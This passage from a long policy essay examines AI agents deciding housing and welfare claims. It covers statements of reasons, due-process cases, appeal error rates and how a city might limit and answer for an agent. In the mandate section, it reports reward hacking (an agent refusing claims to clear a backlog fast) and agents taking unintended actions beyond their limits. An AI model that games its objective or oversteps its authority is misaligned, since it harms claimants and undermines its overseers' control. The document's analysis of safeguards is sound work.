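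Ascher and Lewis think that a rule made this way could easily be arbitrary and capricious. Models' known weaknesses can lead to the errors that *State Farm* lists, since a model that overlooks part of a long record may ignore an important aspect of the problem or contradict the evidence. Agencies that use mathematical models already have to explain their assumptions and defend their methods. Ascher and Lewis would require the same of agencies that use language models, including an explanation of how they worded their instructions and checked the results. An agency may find this hard if it bought the system from someone else. The Center for Progressive Reform points out that SweetREX, a deregulation tool, runs mainly on Gemini, so the government is unlikely to know fully how Gemini's developers trained it.

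Dooling goes further, arguing that AI-drafted justifications can't be lawful at all because officials have a duty to do the reasoning themselves. Notice & Comment's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between* contrasts this with the view of Jack Jones and Burçin Ünel, who expect courts to judge a rule by what it says on its face. A court probably won't ask how officials wrote the rule unless something outside the text suggests that they relied too much on AI. Adam Crews adds that today's judges may ask where the statute mentions any duty to disclose AI use.

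Jones and Ünel's view of what courts will do seems the most likely to be right. A complete ban on AI drafting would also be hard to reconcile with how agencies have always worked, since senior officials sign explanations that their staff wrote. But staff can tell the official which arguments are weak, and an official who has only 12 minutes for an explanation can hardly adopt its reasoning, whoever wrote it. As Coglianese points out in Notice & Comment, officials who wanted a lower ozone limit would still have to review the health evidence and explain their choice.

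Agencies also have a selfish reason to be careful, because under *Chenery* courts hold an agency to the grounds in its document, whoever or whatever drafted them. If a model explains a rule poorly, the agency can lose it even if its own experts could have justified it, because their better reasons would come too late. In an early experiment, *AI-Generated Regulation* (Raso 2025) compared an AI draft with a real Transportation Department rule and found the draft's explanations cursory. The model also gave too much weight to how many people supported a position and too little to their evidence. Today's models would probably do better, but an agency would have to check that before relying on one.

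### What an agent's reasons could contain

An agent's account of its own thinking shouldn't be the only statement of reasons. For Maria's refusal, the city could also keep:

- the record: every document the agent opened, as it stood that day, including the landlord's reply
- the rule: the clause and the version of the guidance that the agent applied
- the facts: who the agent concluded lives in the flat, with the evidence for and against
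- the reruns: what the agent decides when one of those facts is different

The software around the agent can keep the record automatically, so the city doesn't have to trust the agent's summary of what it read. Caputo recommends checking every citation in an AI's explanation against such a record, which would catch invented evidence. Unlike a log, the reruns can show which document mattered.

Suppose the letter blames the brother's income, and the landlord's reply also mentions that Maria often pays late, which the law doesn't let the city consider. The city runs the agent 20 times on each version of the file, since a single run could be a fluke. These are two invented sets of results:

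| File given to the agent | Refusals if the letter is right | Refusals if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The original file | 19 | 19 |
| No evidence that the brother lives there | 1 | 18 |
| No remark about late rent | 19 | 2 |

In the last column, the letter gives a lawful reason, but the late rent is causing the refusals. An officer reading the letter would have no reason to suspect this. If the agent had refused the original file only 11 times out of 20, the city would instead have learned that the outcome was close to a coin toss and that a person should decide.

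*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) tests a similar check, which removes details that hint at a job applicant's race or sex, scores the application again and flags any large change. In tests, reviewing 5% of decisions this way found 55% of the applicants whom the bias had harmed. The city could also run Maria's application again with every fact cited in its letter corrected at the same time. If the agent still refuses, the letter has left out another obstacle, and Maria would waste her time fixing only those listed.

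To rerun a decision, the city needs the same version of the model and saved copies of everything the agent read. As with any test for bias, the city will find only what it thinks to look for. A rerun also shows only which factors affected the result, so a lawyer still has to work out whether the statute allows the agent to consider them.

Some steps don't need any of this. If the agent only establishes the facts and a fixed-rule calculator applies the income limit, the rule explains that part of the decision. Reruns would be most useful for the remaining question of whether the brother "lives with" Maria.

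Reruns are less useful for hardship claims. They could show that the child's sickness affected the agent's decision, but not why the hardship was or wasn't exceptional, and the tests on moral dilemmas suggest that the agent's own explanation would be unreliable. An official who decides such a claim should also write the reasons.

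## Can appeals correct errors made at scale?

A letter with accurate reasons helps Maria only if she opens it, notices the mistake about her brother and appeals before the deadline, and somebody then listens to her. American courts have worked out what that last step requires, mostly in cases about people losing benefits.

### A hearing before the money stops

New York City used to stop people's welfare after a paper review and hold a full hearing only afterwards. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the hearing must come first. People on welfare have little else to live on, and someone who is looking for food is less able to challenge the decision. Recipients must be able to appear in person, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer. The person who decides must give reasons and must not have helped make the decision under review.

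*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) limited this right. George Eldridge, who lost his disability benefits after the review on paper, could have a full hearing later, with back pay if he won, although the wait exceeded a year. The Court found this sufficient after weighing three factors:

- the private interest: disability benefits don't depend on poverty, so Eldridge stood to lose less than someone on welfare
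- the risk of error: the medical evidence was on paper, so an oral hearing would add little
- the government's burden: earlier hearings cost money, and so do benefits paid in the meantime to people who don't qualify

Maria might have a claim too, even though she is only applying, because in *Hamby v. Neel* (2004) a federal appeals court extended due process to applicants for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

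### What cheap decisions do to the balance

A claimant who is wrongly refused loses the same rent money whether a clerk or an agent made the decision. But when decisions take little effort, an office can take more actions against one person based on a single finding. It can stop the benefit, add a penalty and seize a tax refund on the same day, and each step increases the private interest at stake.

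Automation makes the risk of error easier to measure, and a low error rate weighs against giving people more procedure. But an average error rate of 2% may hide a group for whom the software is nearly always wrong, such as tenants who have a relative staying with them. Under *Mathews*, courts consider the general run of cases rather than the rare exceptions, which puts that group at a disadvantage.

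Cheap decisions also make hearings look expensive. Suppose an agent decides a claim for 50 cents and a hearing costs $500. The hearing costs a thousand times as much as the decision, but no more than it did before the city used an agent. A fair calculation would also count the clerk's wages that the city saved.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argues that courts should weigh the cost of expert testimony about software against its benefit in all future cases. When the Supreme Court refused full hearings to nine suspended pupils in *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), it reasoned that every later suspension would need one too. The cost of finding a software fault need not recur, because an expert who finds it in one case can fix it for everyone. If the expert charges $50,000 and one tenant's claim is worth $4,000, a court looking only at that claim would refuse to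 allow the testimony. But if the fault affects 5,000 tenants, the cost is $10 each.

This argument is somewhat weaker for an agent. Correcting a line of code fixes the error in every case. If the city rewrites the agent's instruction about "lives with", the agent will probably follow the new version most of the time, but the city has to test that.

### Rules that nobody debated

Citron argues more broadly that software blurs the line American law draws between making general rules and deciding individual cases. The public can usually comment on a general rule, and a person can have a hearing when an agency decides their case. Programmers who turn policy into code often change the rule by accident, and the software then applies the changed rule to individuals without public comment or a hearing.

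In the mid-2000s, coders put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system, according to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. One error may have imposed unlawful income limits on breast cancer patients, and the system asked people seeking food stamps whether they were beggars. At a hearing, a claimant would find it harder to dispute a rule that nobody has shown her than to dispute her income.

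To repair hearings, Citron would require software to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind every small decision. Agencies would teach hearing officers about automation bias and require them to explain in detail any reliance on the computer. To replace the missing public debate, vendors would publish their code, and independent experts would write difficult test cases to run before launch and after every policy change. Review boards would let the public comment on the design. Citron also suggests that agencies consider not automating informal policies that never went through public comment.

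Audit trails and test cases suit agents well. Publishing code would help much less, because the code wouldn't show how the agent interprets the phrase "lives with". If an office took the suggestion about informal policies literally, it couldn't use most agents, because agents' instructions consist largely of office guidance.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan let a system called MiDAS decide whether people had cheated on unemployment benefits. According to Justia's summary of *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), MiDAS found fraud if someone had earned wages during a quarter but reported no income for any week of it, as would anyone who lost a job halfway through the quarter. The system sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the person's online account, which many people no longer used, and treated a failure to respond as fraud. The state's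 unemployment agency stopped benefits at once and seized wages and tax refunds. Most people learned of the fraud finding after the deadline to appeal had passed.

Those who did appeal usually won. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them and reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest. The penalties could reach four times the original sum. The backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000. In April 2014 one judge blamed a false finding on a "glitch" in MiDAS, according to Government Technology, but the system kept deciding fraud cases by itself for another 15 months.

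The agency eventually reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed, which makes Michigan unusually informative. In Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), it counted 4,955 fraud cases resolved on appeal and 62,784 that people had never appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 unappealed findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. (A better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, described in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).)

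The reversals total about 44,100 findings, or 70% of those nobody had appealed. So an office can't assume its decisions are right because nobody appeals them. The agency adds that most of these people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. They may have owed a repayment, but not a penalty for fraud.

In 2017 Michigan's unemployment agency was refunding $20.8 million. A class action settlement added $20 million, which a court approved in January 2024. About 40,000 people had been falsely accused, but only about 3,000 were in the class (Carr 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). Michigan's highest court had limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan 2022). In a separate federal case, claimants established in 2019 that they had a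 right to a hearing before losing their benefits. But the agency's supervisors won in 2023 because the claimants hadn't shown that these particular procedures broke clearly established law (*Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, Justia 2023).

### Care hours and teachers' scores

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled people eat, dress and move around at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed, but in 2016 the state switched to an algorithm. About 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme then faced cuts, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the claimants' lawyer. State officials answered that many others had gained hours. The Regulatory Review mentions an amputee who lost care for having no "foot problems".

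Seven people sued in January 2017. One of them, Bradley Ledgerwood, has cerebral palsy and had received 56 hours of care a week. A judge stopped the cuts within two weeks, but only for the seven. The state's supreme court upheld the order and ruled that the plaintiffs didn't have to go through the agency's own appeals first, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The ruling was important because an agency appeal might have restored one person's hours but left the formula in place.

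In May 2018 the judge barred the formula for everyone. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, this was because the department hadn't properly told the public about the change before adopting it. The claimants thus won on the rule-making side of Citron's argument. But the department then issued an emergency rule and kept using the formula, which the supreme court allowed by five votes to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

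The state's next system found 30% of people on the programme entirely ineligible, and many lost their care before they could appeal. The same lawyer's *Medicaid Home-Based Care* says the legal team had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. The team sued individual officials and settled for almost $500,000 and a promise to repair the appeals process. Such suits often fail. In an opinion by Judge Smith (2025), a federal appeals court held that Nebraska's immunity barred a class claim over defective notices ending people's Medicaid.

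Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities and at first withheld it as a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court held that the formula was so unreliable that it violated due process. But Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman also describe *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's highest court let a judge rely on a company's secret algorithm in sentencing, partly because the defendant could check the personal data it used. Checking that kind of data would let Maria find the mistake about her brother, but not a misreading of the rule.

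An appeal is of little use if nobody can change one result without changing others. The Houston school district, for example, wanted to dismiss teachers whose pupils' test results had improved too little, according to a private company's secret calculation. Teachers couldn't check their scores, and the district couldn't readily correct a score because recalculating it might change everybody else's. A federal court let the teachers' due process claim proceed in 2017, and the district settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

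### How many errors appeals leave standing

The number of automated decisions is likely to rise. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that Medicaid and the food aid programme SNAP will recheck people's eligibility more often from next year, and that states are giving some of this work to AI.

Suppose a system makes a million decisions and wrongs 2% of the people concerned. If 10% of them appeal and 70% of those appeals succeed, the number of errors left is:

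1,000,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.70) = 18,600

Appeals correct 1,400 of the 20,000 errors. Michigan's figures give a similar result. If judges changed 92% of the 4,955 appealed findings, appeals corrected about 4,560 of roughly 48,700 wrong findings, or 9.4%. This rate is approximate because the 92% includes cases that judges sent back, and the audit may cover a slightly different period. At that rate, appeals would correct about 1,900 of the 20,000 errors and leave about 18,100.

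People appeal more often in some programmes. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman report that the Social Security Administration received over 2.5 million disability claims in 2016, with 700,000 appealed, or about 28%. The third row of the table uses that rate.

| What changes | Errors made | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20,000 | 1,400 | 18,600 |
| Every wronged person who appeals wins | 20,000 | 2,000 | 18,000 |
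| 28% of wronged people appeal | 20,000 | 3,920 | 16,080 |
| The error rate falls to 1% | 10,000 | 700 | 9,300 |
| The office reopens every case with the same fault | 20,000 | 10,700 | 9,300 |

The last row assumes that a single fault causes half of the errors and that the office finds and corrects all of them. Better hearings help least because so few people have one. For appeals alone to correct half of the errors, 71% of wronged people would have to appeal. Halving the error rate leaves as few errors as reopening cases does, and is better for claimants because 10,000 people never suffer the mistake. But an office can't prevent a fault it doesn't know about. In this example, about 700 successful appeals would point to the shared fault, so the office could find it if somebody noticed the pattern.

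Appeals also correct errors in only one direction, since hardly anyone appeals a payment they shouldn't have received.

### Pausing, reopening and sampling

An office could make its agent delay any action that takes something away from a person until the appeal deadline has passed and any appeal has ended. This applies the idea behind *Goldberg* to software. If 1,000 people appeal the loss of $600 a month and each appeal takes three months, the delay costs $1.8 million, of which $540,000 goes to the 30% who lose their appeals. Faster appeals would reduce that cost.

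Pausing does little for Maria because she has no existing payment to continue, though the city could make an interim one. It also doesn't protect people who never see the letter. In Michigan, a pause that ended when someone didn't reply would only have delayed the seizures. The office should have to reach a person who hasn't answered, or get evidence from another source, before taking their money.

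Reopening similar cases would help far more people, but an office must first identify them. If the software applies fixed rules, the office can list every claim that used the faulty rule. An agent's misreading may affect only some files. The city could correct the guidance, run the agent again on every refusal in which household membership mattered, and send an official the claims whose result changed. It should also rerun those claims under the old guidance, because some results will change by chance. Nobody should lose money as a result, or people would fear their neighbours' appeals.

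The law has to impose the duty to reopen decisions, since Robodebt's administrators kept the scheme running after losing tribunal cases. The duty should also depend on a ruling that somebody can challenge, because a rule that binds everyone does great damage if it is wrong, as the Dutch courts showed.

An office needs random audits as well as appeals, because audits find errors that nobody appeals. If officials recheck 1,000 of the million decisions, they should find about 20 errors, and about ten of these would share the fault in the table's last row. That is probably enough to reveal the fault. But if a fault affects only 100 people in the million, the sample has less than a 10% chance of including any of them. Appeals do better here, because ten of the 100 would appeal and seven would win.

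Some audits have to include a phone call, because an auditor who only rereads the file would also see Maria's brother on the register and agree with the refusal.

### May a second AI hear the appeal?

An office with thousands of appeals will be tempted to let another agent decide them, because an agent could answer Maria the same day, while a human hearing might come after her landlord has evicted her. The agent could also check decisions that nobody has appealed, which would remove the largest obstacle to correcting errors at scale.

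Suppose a second agent checks all one million decisions. It shares the misreading that causes half of the errors, so it misses those 10,000, but it catches 60% of the other errors. That is 6,000 errors, more than four times as many as appeals correct. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the correct decisions, officials have to read 15,800 files, which is worth their time because 38% of them contain an error.

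The 10,000 shared errors are the danger because two systems have agreed on each of them. Claimants may give up, and a hearing officer who already trusts computers may trust these results even more. An office can measure the problem before relying on the second agent by testing both agents on 10,000 old claims with reliable answers. If each agent gets 5% (500 claims) wrong and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 25 claims. If both are wrong on 300, the second agent repeats 60% of the first one's mistakes. A model from another vendor that works from the original documents instead of the first agent's summary might repeat fewer of them.

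*Goldberg* also requires a decision-maker who took no part in the original decision. A fresh copy of the same model has no record of Maria's case, but it would bring the same tendencies to her file, so it hardly seems like a new decision-maker. French law already bars the administration from deciding such appeals by algorithm alone. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman point out that in the United States, White House guidance calls for human review of AI-enabled decisions where possible, but citizens can't enforce that guidance.

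An office might offer a choice between an AI ruling in ten minutes and a human hearing in nine months. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that vulnerable people shouldn't be induced to give up basic rights, even if a calculation predicts they'd be better off. Someone who can't pay the rent isn't choosing freely between the two options. But removing the AI option would leave them waiting nine months for a hearing.

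A better arrangement would let the second agent grant an appeal but never finally reject one. If it sided with Maria, the city would pay her that day. Otherwise she would keep her place in the queue for a person, who would decide without seeing the agent's view. The Social Security Administration has used AI in a similar way, moving claimants likely to win forward in the queue and hiding the predictions from the people deciding the cases. It has also used AI to look for appeals that were dismissed on purely procedural grounds but would otherwise have succeeded. An office that let an agent grant appeals would have to audit a sample of the grants, since some claimants would learn what to write to win.

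## Can an agent's authority be limited, and who answers for its acts?

An agent that may grant appeals but never reject them is safe only if it stays within that limit. Now suppose the director of housing in Maria's city gives an agent a much larger job, clearing 6,000 unanswered housing claims. The agent can read the claim files, send email from the city's address, make payments, and start other agents to help. The director needs a way to limit what it does, and Maria needs to know who is responsible if something goes wrong.

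### A mandate for the backlog

"Clear the backlog" is a bad instruction, because the fastest way to clear a claim is to refuse it. The agent could finish within days by closing every claim whose owner doesn't answer an email within two days. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective while defeating the purpose behind it. The statute's purpose is to pay people who qualify, so the director should state that purpose in the instruction.

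The rest of the mandate can be modelled on how officials delegate powers to each other. *Delegation Rights* (2026) defines a person's permission for software to use their online accounts as revocable and limited in scope. The software acts in the account holder's name and gains no rights that the holder lacks. A public office's mandate to an agent needs the same features. For example, if the statute doesn't let the director pay students, the director can't let the agent pay them either.

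A mandate for the backlog might look like this:

| Term | What the director allows | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Paying eligible people who applied before 1 October | Only the agent's reading of the words |
| Listed powers | Reading claim files and the population register, emailing claimants, paying first awards | Logins that open nothing else |
| Reserved for officers | Every refusal, hardship claims, suspected fraud | Refusal letters need an officer's code |
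| Money and time | $3,000 per household, $50,000 a day, until 31 March | The payment system, and logins that expire |
| Helpers | Up to ten, which may read files but not email, pay or start others | Separate, weaker logins |
| Revocation | The director or a deputy may stop everything at any time | One switch that cancels every login |

The right-hand column matters most. A payment system can reliably block a payment of $3,001, but login controls can't establish whether the agent looked up Maria's brother for a proper reason. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. An organisation's technical controls may determine what an agent can access, but they don't determine the legal authority under which it acts.

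The spending limit also protects only against overpayment. Refusing a claim costs the city nothing, so an agent could wrongly refuse all 6,000 claims without reaching the limit. Most of the harm in Robodebt and the Dutch scandal came from denying people money or taking it back. A benefits office therefore needs to reserve refusals for human officials as well as cap payments.

### Borrowing from Congress

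In a 2025 paper on delegating AI governance to AI, Caputo argues that people who hand decisions to AI systems face the same problems as legislatures and courts that oversee expert agencies. The agency knows more than its overseers and may come to pursue something other than its original purpose. Administrative law developed ways to cope with both problems, and Caputo thinks some of them would suit AI: delegating for specific purposes, reserving certain decisions for people, requiring reasons, and letting those affected take part.

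In one of Caputo's examples, a company decides how capable a model must be before it undergoes a full safety evaluation. An AI could research and propose the threshold under clear guidance, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it. In another example, an AI decides where to send the company's limited pool of safety testers, and a human approves any huge shift in their assignments.

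The major questions doctrine translates fairly well to the backlog. The director could presume that the agent has no major power unless the mandate clearly grants it. The agent couldn't start reclaiming old overpayments to free money for new claims merely because its mandate mentioned efficiency. Well-designed computer permissions already work this way, blocking whatever nobody has allowed.

The intelligible-principle test is a much weaker model, because a phrase like "just and reasonable" passes it but would give the agent almost no guidance. Congress can use vague language because an agency usually has to publish rules, defend its budget and answer lawsuits, whereas the agent is subject only to the checks the city sets up.

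The analogy is also weak because Caputo's examples come from AI companies, not benefits offices. In the closest example, Caputo compares how a company should allocate scarce computing power to the distribution of essential benefits. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law often doesn't fit the problems of governing AI. The analysis is more useful to the director as a list of considerations than as a source of rules.

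### Gaps that the agent fills

Even a carefully written mandate from the director will leave things out. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, deals with this through *implied authority*. A human agent may do whatever they reasonably understand the task to need. For example, someone told to send a document by overnight mail may choose the courier. If the document must arrive by 10 a.m. and they can spend up to $100, they may reasonably pay $95 for a service they trust more than a $75 one.

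An AI agent has to fill the same kind of gap. The mandate lets it email claimants, and claimants often ask it to "check with my landlord". An experienced officer would hesitate, because the claimant may not have thought about what an email to the landlord would reveal. Riedl and Desai compare this kind of judgement to *value alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act in line with people's values. They expect it to prevent most plans that are obviously harmful, but not every misjudgement of what the user would have wanted. They mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees.

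Agents also sometimes exceed a limit rather than fill a gap. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions with minimal real-world impact that Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies.

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and question a request that is technically permitted but doubtful in context. They borrow the term *zone of indifference* from research on organisations, where it means the range of orders a subordinate carries out without much thought. Today's models have a wide zone because they comply with nearly anything that doesn't trigger a refusal. A city can't rely on the model to notice every doubtful case, so it should list some of them in advance.

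A sensible first step in limiting the agent's authority is to ask whether the city can undo an action. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter control of irreversible actions, such as sending an email outside the organisation, than of reversible ones, such as drafting it. The agent could therefore draft a letter to a landlord at any time, but an officer would have to send it. Payments are harder to classify because the city can in theory reclaim $3,000, but a tenant who has spent it on rent may not be able to return it. This is a reason to check large awards before paying them, but not to delay every payment.

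### Agents that start agents

Blycha and colleagues point out that an AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense, so the maxim that a delegate may not delegate doesn't bind it. The director therefore can't rely directly on the maxim to limit helpers, and has to put the limit in the mandate and, preferably, in the software.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents' permissions, includes a limit on how many times agents may pass authority along a chain. This limit isn't enough alone, because if each agent may start ten others and the chain may be three links long, the first agent can end up with 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 helpers. Total spending can also multiply. If the main agent and ten helpers each had the $50,000 daily allowance, they could spend $550,000 a day. The city therefore needs one limit for the whole group, and each helper should receive less authority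 than the agent that started it.

A harder problem is that when agents split a task, a legal question can go undecided. Suppose one helper lists the people registered at Maria's address, including her brother. A second helper adds up the income of everyone on the list. The total is over the limit, so the main agent prepares a refusal for an officer. Each agent followed its instructions, but none checked whether the brother "lives with" Maria, which is a legal question. The second helper treated his register entry as the answer, and the officer may see only the total.

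*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can trace such failures by giving them transcripts of failed tasks and asking where things had first gone wrong. On the longer transcripts, which averaged 29 steps, five recent commercial models named the right agent 57% to 82% of the time, but the right step only 25% to 39% of the time. The percentages suggest that this part of the test had only 28 transcripts, so the differences between models may mean little. But even the best result for finding the step is far too low to rely on in a dispute.

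Better records make it easier to find the step that caused a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs and recorded both what each agent was told and what it produced. Their main method found the faulty step 30% of the time with the full records, compared with 17% when it saw only the agents' output and had no description of the system. Letting the investigating software rerun parts of the task raised the figure to 33%. Human experts who labelled the failures independently didn't always agree on the faulty step, so some failures may not have a single clear cause.

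If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, Chen and colleagues count that agent as the cause of the failure, because the task could still have succeeded until then. This makes sense for engineers looking for something to fix. A housing office that assigned responsibility this way would blame the officer who signed Maria's refusal, even if the officer had 72 seconds and saw only the total.

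Maria shouldn't have to find out which helper failed before she can challenge the refusal, and she won't have to if the city is responsible for all of them. The city still needs to find out, because otherwise the same mistake will probably affect other tenants, and because it may want to recover money from a supplier.

### A new model in the same post

Officials often delegate a power to a post instead of a named person. When the deputy director of housing leaves, the next deputy gets the same powers, and nobody has to sign a new delegation. By the same reasoning, a city that gives its agent a mandate could change the underlying model without doing anything else.

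But the city chose the new deputy. If a vendor replaces the model an agent runs on, the vendor has in effect made that choice for the city, and the director may not notice because the logins, spending limits and written instructions stay the same.

The simplest remedy is for the mandate to name the model version and lapse when the version changes. The director would then have to read the test results and authorise the new version. But the city couldn't adopt improvements or security fixes as quickly, and a director who has to sign every month may stop reading the results. A technical officer could approve small updates, provided that the director sees any update that changes decisions.

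This would make the change a new act of delegation inside the city, whereas Caputo's trigger for material model changes concerns the agency's duty to the public. In American law, *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) is an obstacle to that duty. The Supreme Court barred courts from requiring more public comment than the APA does when an agency changes its interpretive rules, which explain how it understands the law. Caputo answers that a model change that materially alters the standard has in fact amended the rule. This is persuasive if the new model applies a different income limit, but less so for "lives with", because a federal agency could reply that only the interpretation of the same words has changed, and *Perez* protects that kind of change.

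### When the agent promises something

Limits on authority protect the city from its agent, but they can hurt people who believed what the agent told them. Suppose the agent emails Maria that she'll receive $600 a month, and she renews her lease because of it. Two months later, an officer finds that she was never entitled to the money, because her brother does live with her and the agent had misread the income limit.

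*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's small claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, would be encouraging if she were dealing with a company. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on the airline's website said passengers could apply for a cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. According to the web page the chatbot linked to, passengers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused to refund the difference between that and the bereavement fare.

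Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt, the customer, received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

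A small-claims tribunal's decision has little authority elsewhere, and the airline defended itself poorly, not even supplying the contract terms it relied on. But the tribunal's main reasoning is simple enough that other courts will probably agree with it.

The US federal government gets very different treatment. In the US Supreme Court's *Federal Crop Insurance Corp v. Merrill* (1947), Idaho farmers wanted to insure 460 acres of spring wheat with a government corporation. They told its local representatives they were planting 400 of those acres where winter wheat had already been sown. The representatives assured them the whole crop was insurable, but a published regulation excluded the 400 acres. Drought then destroyed most of the crop.

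The Court assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay, but held by five votes to four that the government didn't. Anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official is exceeding their authority, even if the official doesn't know it. The regulation had appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so the law treated the farmers as knowing about it. Justice Jackson dissented and thought this absurd, because farmers couldn't be expected to read the whole Register.

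The U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) is closer to Maria's case. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with poor eyesight, received a disability pension and drove a school bus part time. When he was offered overtime, he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn without losing the pension. The specialist gave him the old rule, under which he would lose it only if he exceeded the earnings limit two years in a row, and an official form containing the same rule. Congress had since changed the law so that one year over the limit was enough. Richmond's 1986 earnings of $19,936 exceeded the limit, and he lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

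He didn't get them back, because the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only as a statute provides. The Court reasoned that officials could otherwise spend money against the wishes of Congress by giving bad advice. It added that if the government had to pay for such mistakes, it might give the public less information. An agent could easily repeat the specialist's mistake, since a language model may have learned from text written before the law changed.

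*Richmond* concerns the federal Treasury, so Maria's claim against her city would depend on state law. If her state followed similar reasoning, she would still have the expensive lease but get no benefit. The taxpayer in *Pintarich* also lost after relying on a computer-generated letter from a public office.

A serious argument for protecting public money in this way is that compensation would come at the expense of other residents or services. If the agent sends the same wrong promise to 5,000 people and each loses $3,000, compensating them would cost $15 million. But without compensation, those people bear the loss themselves, even though only the city could have tested the agent. The argument in *Merrill* that people should find out the limits of an official's authority is even weaker when those limits are set out in an agent's unpublished mandate.

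The city therefore seems the right party to bear the loss, up to a limit. A legislature could require it to compensate people for what they reasonably spent in reliance on the promise, without paying them a benefit that the statute denies. Maria might receive the cost of getting out of her lease, but not $600 a month for the rest of it. This fits *Richmond*, in which the Court accepted that Congress can authorise such payments.

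The Court's worry about information would still matter, because a city that has to pay for mistakes might stop its agent from answering any questions. The city would do better to let the agent give general information freely and send any promise about a particular claim through an officer or a reliable calculator. A disclaimer at the bottom of every email shouldn't count as a safeguard, because it would put the risk back on the people least able to check the answer.

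### Identity papers, logs and liability

Several recent proposals are meant to make it easier to identify who is responsible for an agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. The owner issues an unforgeable digital credential that works only for that agent. In the paper's example, Alice lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two dates, after which the permission expires automatically. A city could issue a similar credential for the backlog, though it should name the director's office because an individual may change jobs.

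Blycha and colleagues propose a more ambitious scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. A public registry would link every agent to an identified legal person. Each agent would carry legal terms in machine-readable form, and software would check each of its acts against them before the act took effect. Helper agents' credentials would derive from the main agent's, so cancelling the main agent's registration would stop them all.

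The registry would help Maria most, because any landlord, bank or tenant who received an email from the agent could find out who was answerable for it. Checking legal terms before each act is less certain to work. Software can check whether the agent has spent $50,000, but it would need the same judgement as the agent to check whether the agent interpreted "lives with" correctly. Blycha and colleagues list drafting among the limits of their scheme and testing in practice among its open questions.

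Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks" for long chains of agents, where responsibility can be spread so widely that nobody seems to hold it. At these points, an agent must either take on liability for everything that happens further down the chain or go back to a human for authority. An AI agent has no money to cover liability, so the first option only makes sense if a company will cover it. The second option is the useful one for a housing office, whose agent should have to ask an officer before it enlists another organisation's agent.

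Knowing who was involved from identity and logs doesn't settle who is liable. Blycha and colleagues argue that an organisation can't escape liability by saying that its agent behaved unpredictably, because published incidents have made this a known risk that the organisation should have prepared for. They treat strict liability, under which an organisation pays even if it was careful, as an open question. They warn that it could discourage the use of agents if organisations have no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

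Strict liability seems easier to justify for a public office than for a small business. The office can spread the cost over many taxpayers, and Maria couldn't take her claim elsewhere. She would also struggle to prove carelessness when the city holds all the logs.

Suppliers may share the cost. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), in which a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed against a company selling AI screening software, on the theory that it had acted as the agent of the employers using it. The court didn't decide whether the claim was right. Blycha and colleagues also note that under EU product liability law, a product's ability to keep learning after its sale counts in judging whether it is defective. But that law provides compensation for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it probably wouldn't cover a benefit that never arrived. For that,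 the city would mostly depend on its contract with the vendor.

### Making the agent itself a delegate

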